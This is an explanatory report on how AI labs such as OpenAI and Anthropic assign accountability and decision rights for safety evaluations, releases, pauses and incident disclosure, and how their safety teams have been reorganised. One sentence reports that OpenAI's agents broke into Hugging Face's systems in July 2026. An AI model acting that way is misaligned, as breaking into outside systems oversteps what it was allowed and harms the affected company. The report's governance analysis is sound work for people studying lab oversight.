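# Accountability and the growth of safety teams in AI labs

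## What safety teams in AI labs do and why fast growth strains them

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people who test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, and advise on whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. These people, whether in one team or several, make up the lab's safety function. How well they work depends partly on their science and partly, as in any large company, on who answers for decisions, who leads, how new staff learn the job, and how quickly people settle disagreements.

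### From training to release

Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from safety frameworks, the published policies in which a lab states what it will test for, what safeguards it will require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compares twelve of these policies. It covers what the companies promise, not what they have done.

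When a lab begins to train a new model, its safety staff start by writing threat models, which describe how the model could lead to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known pathogen. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. From each threat model the staff derive a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework has two levels. The company requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical", whether or not it plans to release it. Testing therefore has to start before the model is finished, and nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test, typically during training, before deployment and again afterwards.

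The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations. In biology, staff may compare the model's long answers with those of experts, or run an uplift trial to see how much the model helps novices with a task. According to METR, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included uplift trials, a check on whether the model could automate work towards acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of laboratory questions. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Seven of the policies commit companies to eliciting a model's full capabilities, which takes skilled people and time.

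If the model comes near a threshold, the lab needs safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get from the model, through trained refusals, automatic filters or restricted access. Safety staff try to break these safeguards, then write a risk report on the test results, what the safeguards do and how much risk remains.

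The report and accompanying advice go to whoever decides on release. They can approve or refuse it, or limit who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but gave more than 50 organisations access to help them strengthen their defences, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). A lab's own staff may also use a model before any customer does, and this internal deployment needs a separate decision.

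Safety staff still have to watch for misuse and fix what fails after a model is released. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that attackers may get round its filters and monitoring, or that these may become outdated or be switched off by accident, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

### Doing, answering and deciding

In this report, responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work, and accountability is the duty of a named person or body to answer for a decision and its result. A decision right is the recognised authority to make or block a particular decision.

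The head of biology testing at a lab, for example, has responsibility for the evaluation because she has to run it and write it up. If only the chief executive can release or hold the model, she has no decision right over the release. If nobody expects her to explain a bad release to the board, she has no accountability for it either. If the lab then names her as the person who answers for the biological safety of every launch, and changes nothing else, she becomes accountable for a decision that the chief executive still makes. The safety function would look stronger on an organisation chart, but she still could not stop a launch.

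### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people could act, each may feel less pressure to do so. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Darley and Latané (1968) tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put each student alone in a small room, ostensibly to discuss the problems of college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and in his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

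| Other bystanders the student believed present | Students tested | Reported before the tape cut the victim off | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one bystander reports by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Every student who believed she was the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those in the largest groups. Those who didn't report it were concerned, and many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about whether to act. With others present, the duty to help and any later blame seemed shared, and somebody might already have gone for help.

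The last column of the table uses a formula from the paper. If each of *n* bystanders independently helps with probability *P*, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Five hesitant bystanders are together about as likely to produce a report by the cut-off as one who thinks she is alone, but the victim waits longer for help. At 45 seconds, a lone bystander had helped in about half of cases, while the calculated chance that any of five had helped was zero. For a lab, then, the experiment is more relevant to how soon someone raises a problem than to whether anyone ever does.

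Darley and Latané's experiment gives a reason to suspect that unclear responsibility slows a lab down, but it does not show by how much. Some of its conditions do occur in companies. The students sat in cubicles and could not see whether anyone else had acted, and they worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment. Similarly, an engineer who notices an odd test result may not know whether another team has already reported it, and may not want to hold up a launch over what could be nothing. But the samples were small, and the main comparison used only women from introductory psychology courses. Safety staff also know one another, have job titles, and usually have days rather than seconds to respond. Darley and Latané noted that their set-up differed from emergencies in which bystanders interact, and that communication might have counteracted the effect.

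### The problem of many hands

Diffusion of responsibility affects whether anyone acts in time, and a related problem arises afterwards, when people ask who should answer for what happened. Thompson (1980), in *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

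Suppose a released model gives a criminal serious help with a cyberattack. The evaluators had tested an earlier version, and the safeguards team had built its filter around their findings. The product team had later opened the model to a new class of customer, and an executive had approved the launch based on a short summary. Each did a tolerable job of one part. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The imagined lab seems closer to fragmentation, because someone was responsible for each part, although no one was responsible for checking that the parts still fitted together.

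Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that the usual responses of blaming only individuals or only the organisation both fail. Blaming only individuals often punishes people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. He also rejects the excuse that "someone else would have" done the same, because it would clear everyone.

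Thompson defends the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The head of biology testing can fairly plead a kind of compulsion if she is held to account for a launch she could not stop. The chief executive who never saw her results will plead ignorance, but Thompson does not accept that plea from an official who should have expected this type of mistake. His example, which fits AI labs well, is that an executive should foresee that safety may suffer when there are strong incentives to finish quickly.

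Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance and making them responsible for monitoring the organisation's structure and recommending changes. They must be independent and know the organisation well. These requirements conflict, since much inside knowledge comes from long working relationships with the people under review. Thompson also concedes the irony that his proposal addresses the problem of many hands by adding a few more people, with more precise duties.

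### How fast the labs and their models change

Growth makes both difficulties worse. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the registration statement for its share sale, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Observer reports roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. On these numbers, more than half of the staff in September had joined in the previous nine months. An engineer in a company of 900 may know who deals with a strange biology result, but when most of her colleagues are new, somebody has to write that person's name down.

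The figures for OpenAI are less certain. Mint's *AI boom?* cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the company had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales.

Neither set of numbers shows how many people work on safety, but the amount of material to check appears to be growing faster than the number of people. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) summarises an internal study by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company. The study found that by August 2026, AI agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in research organisations. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer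 contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of useful work and of how many dangerous-capability evaluations a lab needs, but the increase suggests that more changes reach a lab's systems than its staff can follow informally.

The leading AI model also changes quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from benchmark results, as an aggregate measure of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some changes came much faster. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro as released on 31 March 2025 and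 OpenAI's o3 as released 16 days later, on 16 April.

Epoch's seven-week figure is better read as a measure of how much of its lead a lab could lose by delaying a release. A lab that expects to lead for seven weeks and spends three more on safeguards may give up a large part of its advantage. The figure doesn't measure the time available for testing, which can begin long before release. Epoch also counts models, so a lead ends even when a lab overtakes its own model.

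Anthropic acknowledges this pressure. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, and it told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly for legal protection, so the warning is weak evidence about whether testing has already fallen behind, though it is good evidence that the company sees the problem.

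### Three claims, and why the evidence is hard to read

If unclear duties slow people down and growth makes duties less clear, the natural advice is to make responsibility clear. Whether this makes safety work faster and more coherent needs to be tested. It would count against the claim if teams with named owners were no faster or more consistent than teams without them, if the owner became a bottleneck, or if colleagues stopped looking for problems because they saw that as the owner's job.

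A similar claim is that safety teams work faster and more coherently under leaders who are experts in the work. Evidence against it would include comparable teams that did as well under general managers, and expert leaders who favoured their own specialism and neglected other risks.

The remaining claim is that internal factions delay safety work. Testing it requires distinguishing two kinds of delay. Factional delay occurs when groups dispute who decides or what the goal is, even though they already have the evidence they need to decide. Warranted delay occurs when a lab deliberately takes time to gather evidence or build safeguards. Factions would matter less than claimed if most slow decisions turned out to be warranted. If disputes regularly exposed errors that a united group would have missed, some factional delay would be useful.

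Such tests are hard to run on AI labs because there are few labs to compare. METR found only twelve companies with published frameworks, and fewer still compete to build the most capable models. Labs also change several things at once. OpenAI, for example, has reorganised its safety staff while its workforce, products and models were all changing, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reorganisation. Labs also keep much of the evidence secret. Outsiders see released models and published reports, but they seldom learn that a launch was delayed or that an executive overruled a warning.

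Most people who describe these events have an interest in how the events look. Companies are recruiting, selling products and, in Anthropic's case, selling shares. Staff who leave may have principled reasons to speak, grievances, or both, and they know their own part of the company best. Even when a decision is well publicised, it can be hard to tell who made it. Observer attributes the decision to withhold Claude Mythos to Anthropic Labs, a unit that develops experimental products. Labs may have had the right to make one of the most consequential safety choices of the year, or it may only have carried out what senior executives had already decided. One business-press profile is not enough to tell which.

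## Deciding who answers for each safety decision

Outsiders may never learn who decided to keep Claude Mythos from the public, but people inside a lab need to know who makes such decisions when a launch is days away. A lab can settle this by listing the decisions that affect safety, with names beside each one, and having staff agree on the list before a particular launch makes the answer contentious.

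### The decisions and the roles

A lab has seven main safety decisions to make: whether to start a large training run, whether to let its own staff use the new model, whether the model has reached a capability threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, whether to release the model, whether to pause, and whether to tell outsiders about an incident. These decisions call for different knowledge, so a lab shouldn't treat them as one question about whether a model is safe. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the lab has to assess evidence, and the answer shouldn't depend on how much money the launch will bring in. The release decision is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and for what benefit.

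For each decision, the lab fills five roles. One person gathers the evidence and recommends an answer. Another makes the decision and is accountable for the result. Someone else may have the right to block it. The decider must consult certain people but need not follow their advice, and a named deputy acts if she is away. The table shows one reasonable way to fill these roles in an imaginary lab of several thousand people.

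| Decision | Recommends | Decides | Can block | Consulted | Acts in an absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Head of training | Head of research | Head of safety | Head of security | Deputy head of research |
| Allow internal deployment | Head of safeguards | Head of research | Head of safety | Head of security | Deputy head of research |
| Declare a threshold reached | Evaluation lead for that risk | Head of safety | Nobody | Outside experts | Deputy head of safety |
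| Accept safeguards | Head of safeguards | Head of safety | Head of security | Staff who attack the safeguards | Deputy head of safety |
| Release | Head of safety | Chief executive | Board's safety committee | Product, legal, outside evaluators | An executive named in advance |
| Pause training or access | Anyone | Head of safety for three days, then chief executive | Nobody for three days | Head of research | Safety officer on call |
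| Disclose an incident | Incident lead | Chief executive | Nobody, where the law requires disclosure | Legal, security, those affected | General counsel |

The head of safety decides on thresholds because an executive with a launch target has a reason to read an ambiguous result generously. The chief executive decides on release because nobody lower down can answer for both the risk and the business. Pausing is deliberately easier than releasing because a needless pause only causes a delay, whereas a lab cannot get a model's weights back once it has published them.

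The table contains few rights to block, because each one adds a place where work can stall. If five people could each block a launch, and each independently objected to one launch in ten, about 41% of launches would meet at least one objection (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). In practice, people tend to object to the same worrying models, so the share would be lower, but still well above one in ten unless they nearly always agreed.

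The entries should be people, not teams, because listing "the safety team" puts each member in the position of the students in Darley and Latané's larger groups. The lab also needs a rule for when it can reach neither the decider nor the deputy. In that case, a release should wait, because if silence counts as consent, a launch can go ahead without anyone having decided on it.

### Who decides on a release

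METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve policies it compared, but the comparison dates from December 2025 and already needs updating. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, all dated between February and July 2026.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. "Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may decide without the group's recommendation, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding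 it, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster".

The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the section on decision-making does not require leadership to wait for the committee before a launch. The board could order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but by then people would have used it.

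Anthropic splits the decision between its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. Subject experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. Both documents then go to the chief executive and the officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development that follows. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. This lets the board see whether the company's own experts objected, though normally only after the approval.

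Anthropic requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve the report themselves in one case, when marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Executives in a race have a strong motive to reason this way, so the extra approval makes sense. But the rule doesn't identify who judges whether the role was major. The chief executive and the officer review the report in which the argument appears, so they may in practice decide whether they need permission. Readers can also differ over when the rule applies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based on" such an assessment, which is a lower bar than a major role.

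Anthropic's policy has no tie-breaker either. The officer's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so she appears able to block the chief executive, which would be more power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. The policy's governance section does not confirm this or specify who appoints the officer and who acts when she is away.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were vaguer in the frameworks they published in 2025, which they may since have revised. Google DeepMind sent response plans for models near a threshold to "appropriate" governance bodies and gave three councils as examples, but didn't specify which would make the final decision. Meta had research and product teams assess the remaining risk, then left the release decision to an unnamed leadership team. xAI came closest to naming a person, since it planned to designate "risk owners" for particular risks,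 but it didn't make clear whether an owner could stop a launch. METR found conditions for halting deployment in all three policies, but conditions for halting development only in Google DeepMind's and Meta's.

The heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that includes oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, according to Vellante (2026) in *The AI control gap*. These committees may add a layer of oversight above management, but Vellante points out that the accord creates no public authority to penalize companies that ignore it.

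### Decisions before and after a release

The labs have written more clearly about release than about other decisions, such as whether a model has reached a threshold. In one passage, OpenAI allows the Safety Advisory Group to "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold and then to recommend safeguards. In another, leadership makes all final decisions. It is unclear whether a chief executive who thought the group had misread the evidence could overturn the finding or only choose what to do about it. This matters because the finding triggers the requirement for stronger safeguards.

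OpenAI's rules for training and internal use have been changing since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before public release. The company added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by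 the board committee. The word "may" makes it unclear whether the group sees every case, and the passage does not identify who signs the review.

A similar gap appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not specify who approves it.

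Anthropic's officer has a duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, which should cover internal use. But the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Having to explain a decision afterwards may encourage care, but neither rule gives anyone a chance to object before the decision is made.

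Responsibility for disclosing incidents is the least clear. Under OpenAI's response plan, teams sort, investigate and contain incidents, then analyse whether the law requires a report. The public text does not name the person who makes the final decision. Anthropic will promptly notify its board of a substantiated breach of its policy that involves a material safety risk, and "may" tell the public, but it doesn't specify who decides whether to do so.

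Reorganisations can also make job titles in these documents obsolete. OpenAI's May governance framework lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes. In August the company denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the preparedness team. It told The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Whether or not the team still existed, someone reading the framework in August could not have been sure whom to ask.

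Staff may be no better informed than outsiders. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and politics: "I could never really tell what we had promised". They also did not know whether the company had kept its safety promises or who was working on them. This is one anonymous account from before the latest changes, but it describes the problem that a written list of owners should solve.

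| Lab | Recommends | Decides on release | Can block or reverse | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board can reverse | Whether leadership can overturn a threshold finding; who signs reviews of training and internal use; who decides on disclosure |
| Anthropic | Subject experts who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | What happens if the two deciders disagree; who stands in for the officer; who judges what counts as a major role |
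| Google DeepMind (2025) | Teams that prepare the safety case | "Appropriate" governance bodies | The same bodies | Which body has the last word |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams | A leadership team | Unclear | Who sits on the leadership team |
| xAI (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Whether a risk owner can stop a launch |

### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have long divided such duties using the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks day to day. The second line advises, monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could expose risks that nobody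 covers, make risk management more effective, and help the board oversee executives.

In a lab, the first line includes the researchers who train models and the product teams who ship them. The safety function is harder to place because its members do two kinds of work. Building a misuse filter is first-line work, while judging whether the filter is good enough is second-line work. Someone who does both is judging her own work, so in the table of roles above, the head of safeguards recommends and the head of safety decides. The separation is only partial if one reports to the other.

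Schuett argues for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, and AI risks are hard to assess, so a board that relies on executives for information may misunderstand both the risk and the company's defences. Internal auditors who are independent of senior management could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate account, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also lists drawbacks. Audit adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last drawback may be the most serious for a lab, since few people understand dangerous-capability evaluations well enough to audit them, and most who do already work in the teams under audit. Schuett bases the argument on practice in other industries, not on a test in AI labs.

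Anthropic has parts of a third line. It promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, without saying who will conduct them, and a third-party review about once a year. The outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were good. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, oversees the policy and receives reports of violations. To limit this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff report violations to at least one other executive who does not answer to the officer, and sends complaints about the officer's conduct to at least one board member.

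### The European duty to allocate responsibility

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns a similar scheme into a commitment. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, at every level of the company. They must allocate four kinds of responsibility:

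- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces the risks, which can sit with a committee of the board
- ownership of the risks and of the response to serious incidents, which can sit with executives such as the head of research or product, who then assign parts of it to managers below them
- support and monitoring, which can sit with an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product
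- assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate, which can sit with the head of internal audit

Under this scheme, the owner of a risk is the executive whose work creates it, not the head of safety. This makes sense because a head of research can reduce a risk by changing what the company trains, while a head of safety can often only ask for such changes. But the owner also benefits from going ahead, so the scheme depends heavily on whether the monitoring executive can stop her. Signatories also agree to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

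OpenAI's public response to this duty is thin. The section of its governance framework on allocating responsibility assigns compliance to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code, and gives the Irish company's board oversight for EU purposes. For more detail, it refers readers back to the 2025 decision-making rules. The public document is a summary, and the full version may name executives, but the summary doesn't name anyone to whom an engineer could take a worrying test result. It also doesn't make clear how the Irish board's oversight relates to the powers of the main board's safety committee.

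### A cyber result five days before launch

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on a Tuesday. Its cyber evaluation has 40 hard tasks that each require the model to find and exploit a software flaw, and the lab treats a score of 50% as a sign that the model has reached its threshold. On the Thursday before the release, the model solves 18 tasks, or 45%. With so few tasks, chance alone could shift the score by about 15 percentage points either way. The testers also suspect that the model would do better with improved tools.

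In one version of the lab, everyone knows that the head of safety has the right to decide on thresholds. The evaluation lead sends her the result on Thursday afternoon. She orders a second run with better tools, finds the computing power for it, and asks the safeguards team to start work as if the model had crossed the threshold. (OpenAI has a similar rule, under which work on safeguards starts once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.) By Saturday night the model has solved 23 tasks, and on Sunday she declares the threshold reached. On Monday the safeguards team reports that the filter catches direct requests for attack code but misses requests that a user splits across several conversations. She recommends releasing the model only to vetted security firms until the team has fixed this. The chief executive agrees that evening, and the general launch moves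 back ten days, a delay that is warranted because the lab uses the time to repair a known fault.

In the other version, the lab has an evaluation group, a safety committee and a launch council, and each believes it only advises. The evaluation group reports that the model scored below the threshold and that testing was incomplete, and considers its job done. On Friday the safety committee recommends "further testing if the schedule allows", because it thinks the launch council decides. On Monday the council notes the advice and assumes the committee would have objected if it were worried. Nobody orders a second run, and the lab releases the model on Tuesday without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

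The same confusion can also slow the lab down. If a senior engineer asks who approved the cyber result, the three bodies may spend a week working out which of them should have approved it before starting the second run. The launch then slips by more than ten days. The first week is factional delay, because the lab learns nothing about the model during it.

The comparison makes having a single decider look better than it is, because the one in the example is careful. A careless one could have seen that 45% is less than 50% and cleared the model within an hour. Giving one person a clear right to decide makes it more likely that the decision gets made, but not that it is made well, so the lab should also require her to write down her reasons where colleagues can read them.

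Labs sometimes make threshold decisions quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. It based this conclusion on evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments. The opening of the announcement attributes the conclusion to "us", so the case is weak evidence that having a single owner helps.

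### Scapegoats and single points of failure

A company can name an owner mainly to have someone to dismiss if things go wrong. Thompson's warning about blaming people who could not have prevented the harm applies here. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a related problem, in which people with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. The head of biology testing who became accountable without gaining a decision right is in much the same position. Such an arrangement can be worse than having no owner, because the dismissal looks like a remedy and the company may change nothing else.

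The best protection is to give whoever is accountable for a decision the authority to make it, along with the money, computing power and information to use that authority. Anthropic goes some way towards this by having its officer approve relevant decisions, review major contracts for consistency with the policy, and oversee whether the work has enough resources. At OpenAI the chief executive controls both the decision and the budget, so the accountability is in the right place, but the chair of the Safety Advisory Group is more exposed to blame. In 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the chair's work included "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary, but under the framework she advises on those safeguards and leadership decides. After a bad launch, people who remembered only the spokesperson's description could blame her for a decision the chief executive had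 made.

A single owner can also fall ill, resign or be wrong. A deputy can cover absences, provided that she sees the same evidence as the owner throughout. She should also come from the same side of the company as the owner. If the head of product stands in for the head of safety, a lab under pressure could schedule its hardest decisions for when the head of safety is away.

Whoever makes a safety decision can get it wrong, so there should be a right of appeal. An evaluation lead who thinks the head of safety has misread a result should be able to take it to the chief executive, and the head of safety should be able to take a disputed release to the board. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules fully provide for this. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions, and any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation, but the rules do not give the advisory group's chair a right to appeal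 a disputed launch before it happens. Anthropic comes closer because it sends internal criticism to its board, though the criticism usually arrives after the decision.

If every decision can be appealed indefinitely, the named owner becomes one more adviser, and the lab is back to the three bodies in the example. A time limit helps. The person appealing might have one day to put the case in writing and the board committee two days to answer, while the lab holds the model back. Three days is a long delay for a lab that expects to lead its rivals for only a few weeks, so only a few named people should be able to appeal, and only against decisions that the lab can't easily undo.

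Volume may be the harder problem, because one person can weigh a handful of major releases a year but not every update to every model. OpenAI limits the load by applying its framework only to models and changes that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't already address. Smaller versions of a model that has not crossed the "High" threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. That power is important because a model the group rules out of scope does not go through the rest of the process.

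Colleagues may still stop looking for problems once someone else officially owns them. Giving many employees access to the evidence partly addresses this risk. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Employees have less to do when they are sent a report than when they must request a summary, and an engineer who doesn't yet suspect a problem has little reason to request one.

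## Choosing where the safety team sits in the company

A lab that has named who makes each safety decision still has to choose whom that person reports to. Two heads of safety can have the same formal rights, but if one reports to the chief executive and the other to the head of research, they will hear about problems at different times and face different consequences for raising them.

### Four arrangements

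A lab can have a central safety team, whose executive reports to the chief executive and covers every serious risk. A team inside research may do the same work, but its leader reports to whoever is in charge of training new models. A lab can instead split the work by risk and embed its specialists in product teams, so that the cyber expert reports to the manager of a coding product and the biology expert to the manager of a science product. Or it can have no separate safety team and expect each engineer to look after safety in her own work.

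Suppose a model halfway through training becomes much better at finding software flaws. A safety researcher in the research division may notice that afternoon, because she sees the same test results as the people training the model, and she can ask them to change the training data while that is still easy. A central safety team might not get the model until weeks later, when the remaining choices are to add a filter, restrict access or delay the launch. But its leader can take the problem straight to the chief executive, while the researcher has to persuade a boss who wants the model finished. A safety specialist embedded with the engineers who build filters can get one built quickly, but the manager who sets her pay may have a launch target. Without a safety team, the engineer who notices the result has to work out alone whether it matters, usually with other work waiting.

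Splitting the work by risk also makes the total risk harder to see. Suppose a chief executive would accept a 4% chance of a serious incident from a launch, and three specialists each find a 2% chance in their own area and approve. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 5.9% (1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>), more than the executive would accept, even though none of the specialists made a mistake. Real estimates are far less precise. Risks can also combine, for example if a model's hacking ability helps a user get around the filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

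The table gives the usual tendencies. They are inferences from who reports to whom, not measurements.

| Arrangement | Early influence | Independence | View across risks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team under its own executive | Weak, unless it has access during training | Strongest, if it controls its own budget | Good | Slow handovers, and a queue when several launches coincide |
| Team inside research | Strong | Weak when the head of research wants to ship | Good for the model, weaker for the products built on it | Fast during training |
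| Embedded staff split by risk | Strong within each team | Weak, because managers with launch targets set priorities and pay | Poor, unless someone combines the results | Fast for one risk, slow for problems that cross several |
| No separate team | Depends on individual engineers | None | None | Fast releases, but repairs wait for a volunteer |

### OpenAI's changes from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff repeatedly. In 2023 it gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, and replaced his division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, and Preparedness would assess the dangers of the company's large models. Superalignment would look for ways to ensure that AI systems more capable than humans act as people intend.

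OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had pledged a fifth of its computing power, in May 2024 after both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. He thought people had given up one by one, without coordinating. This is one former employee's estimate, but it suggests that OpenAI lost safety staff as well as the team.

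On 25 September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. A month later the AGI Readiness team ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment lasted until early 2026, when OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

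Lists of OpenAI's disbanded safety teams usually include Mission Alignment, but it is unclear how much safety work ended when the team was disbanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes it as Superalignment's successor. Platformer describes a team that promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) gives the company's own description, in which the team worked to keep AI systems safe and "consistently aligned with human values". With seven people and such a broad task, the team probably did little pre-launch testing, so counting disbanded teams may overstate how much testing capacity OpenAI lost.

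The July 2026 change went further because it moved the staff who do that testing. Zeff reported in Wired that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese. The memo and Chen's public statement document the new reporting line well, but Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not well documented.

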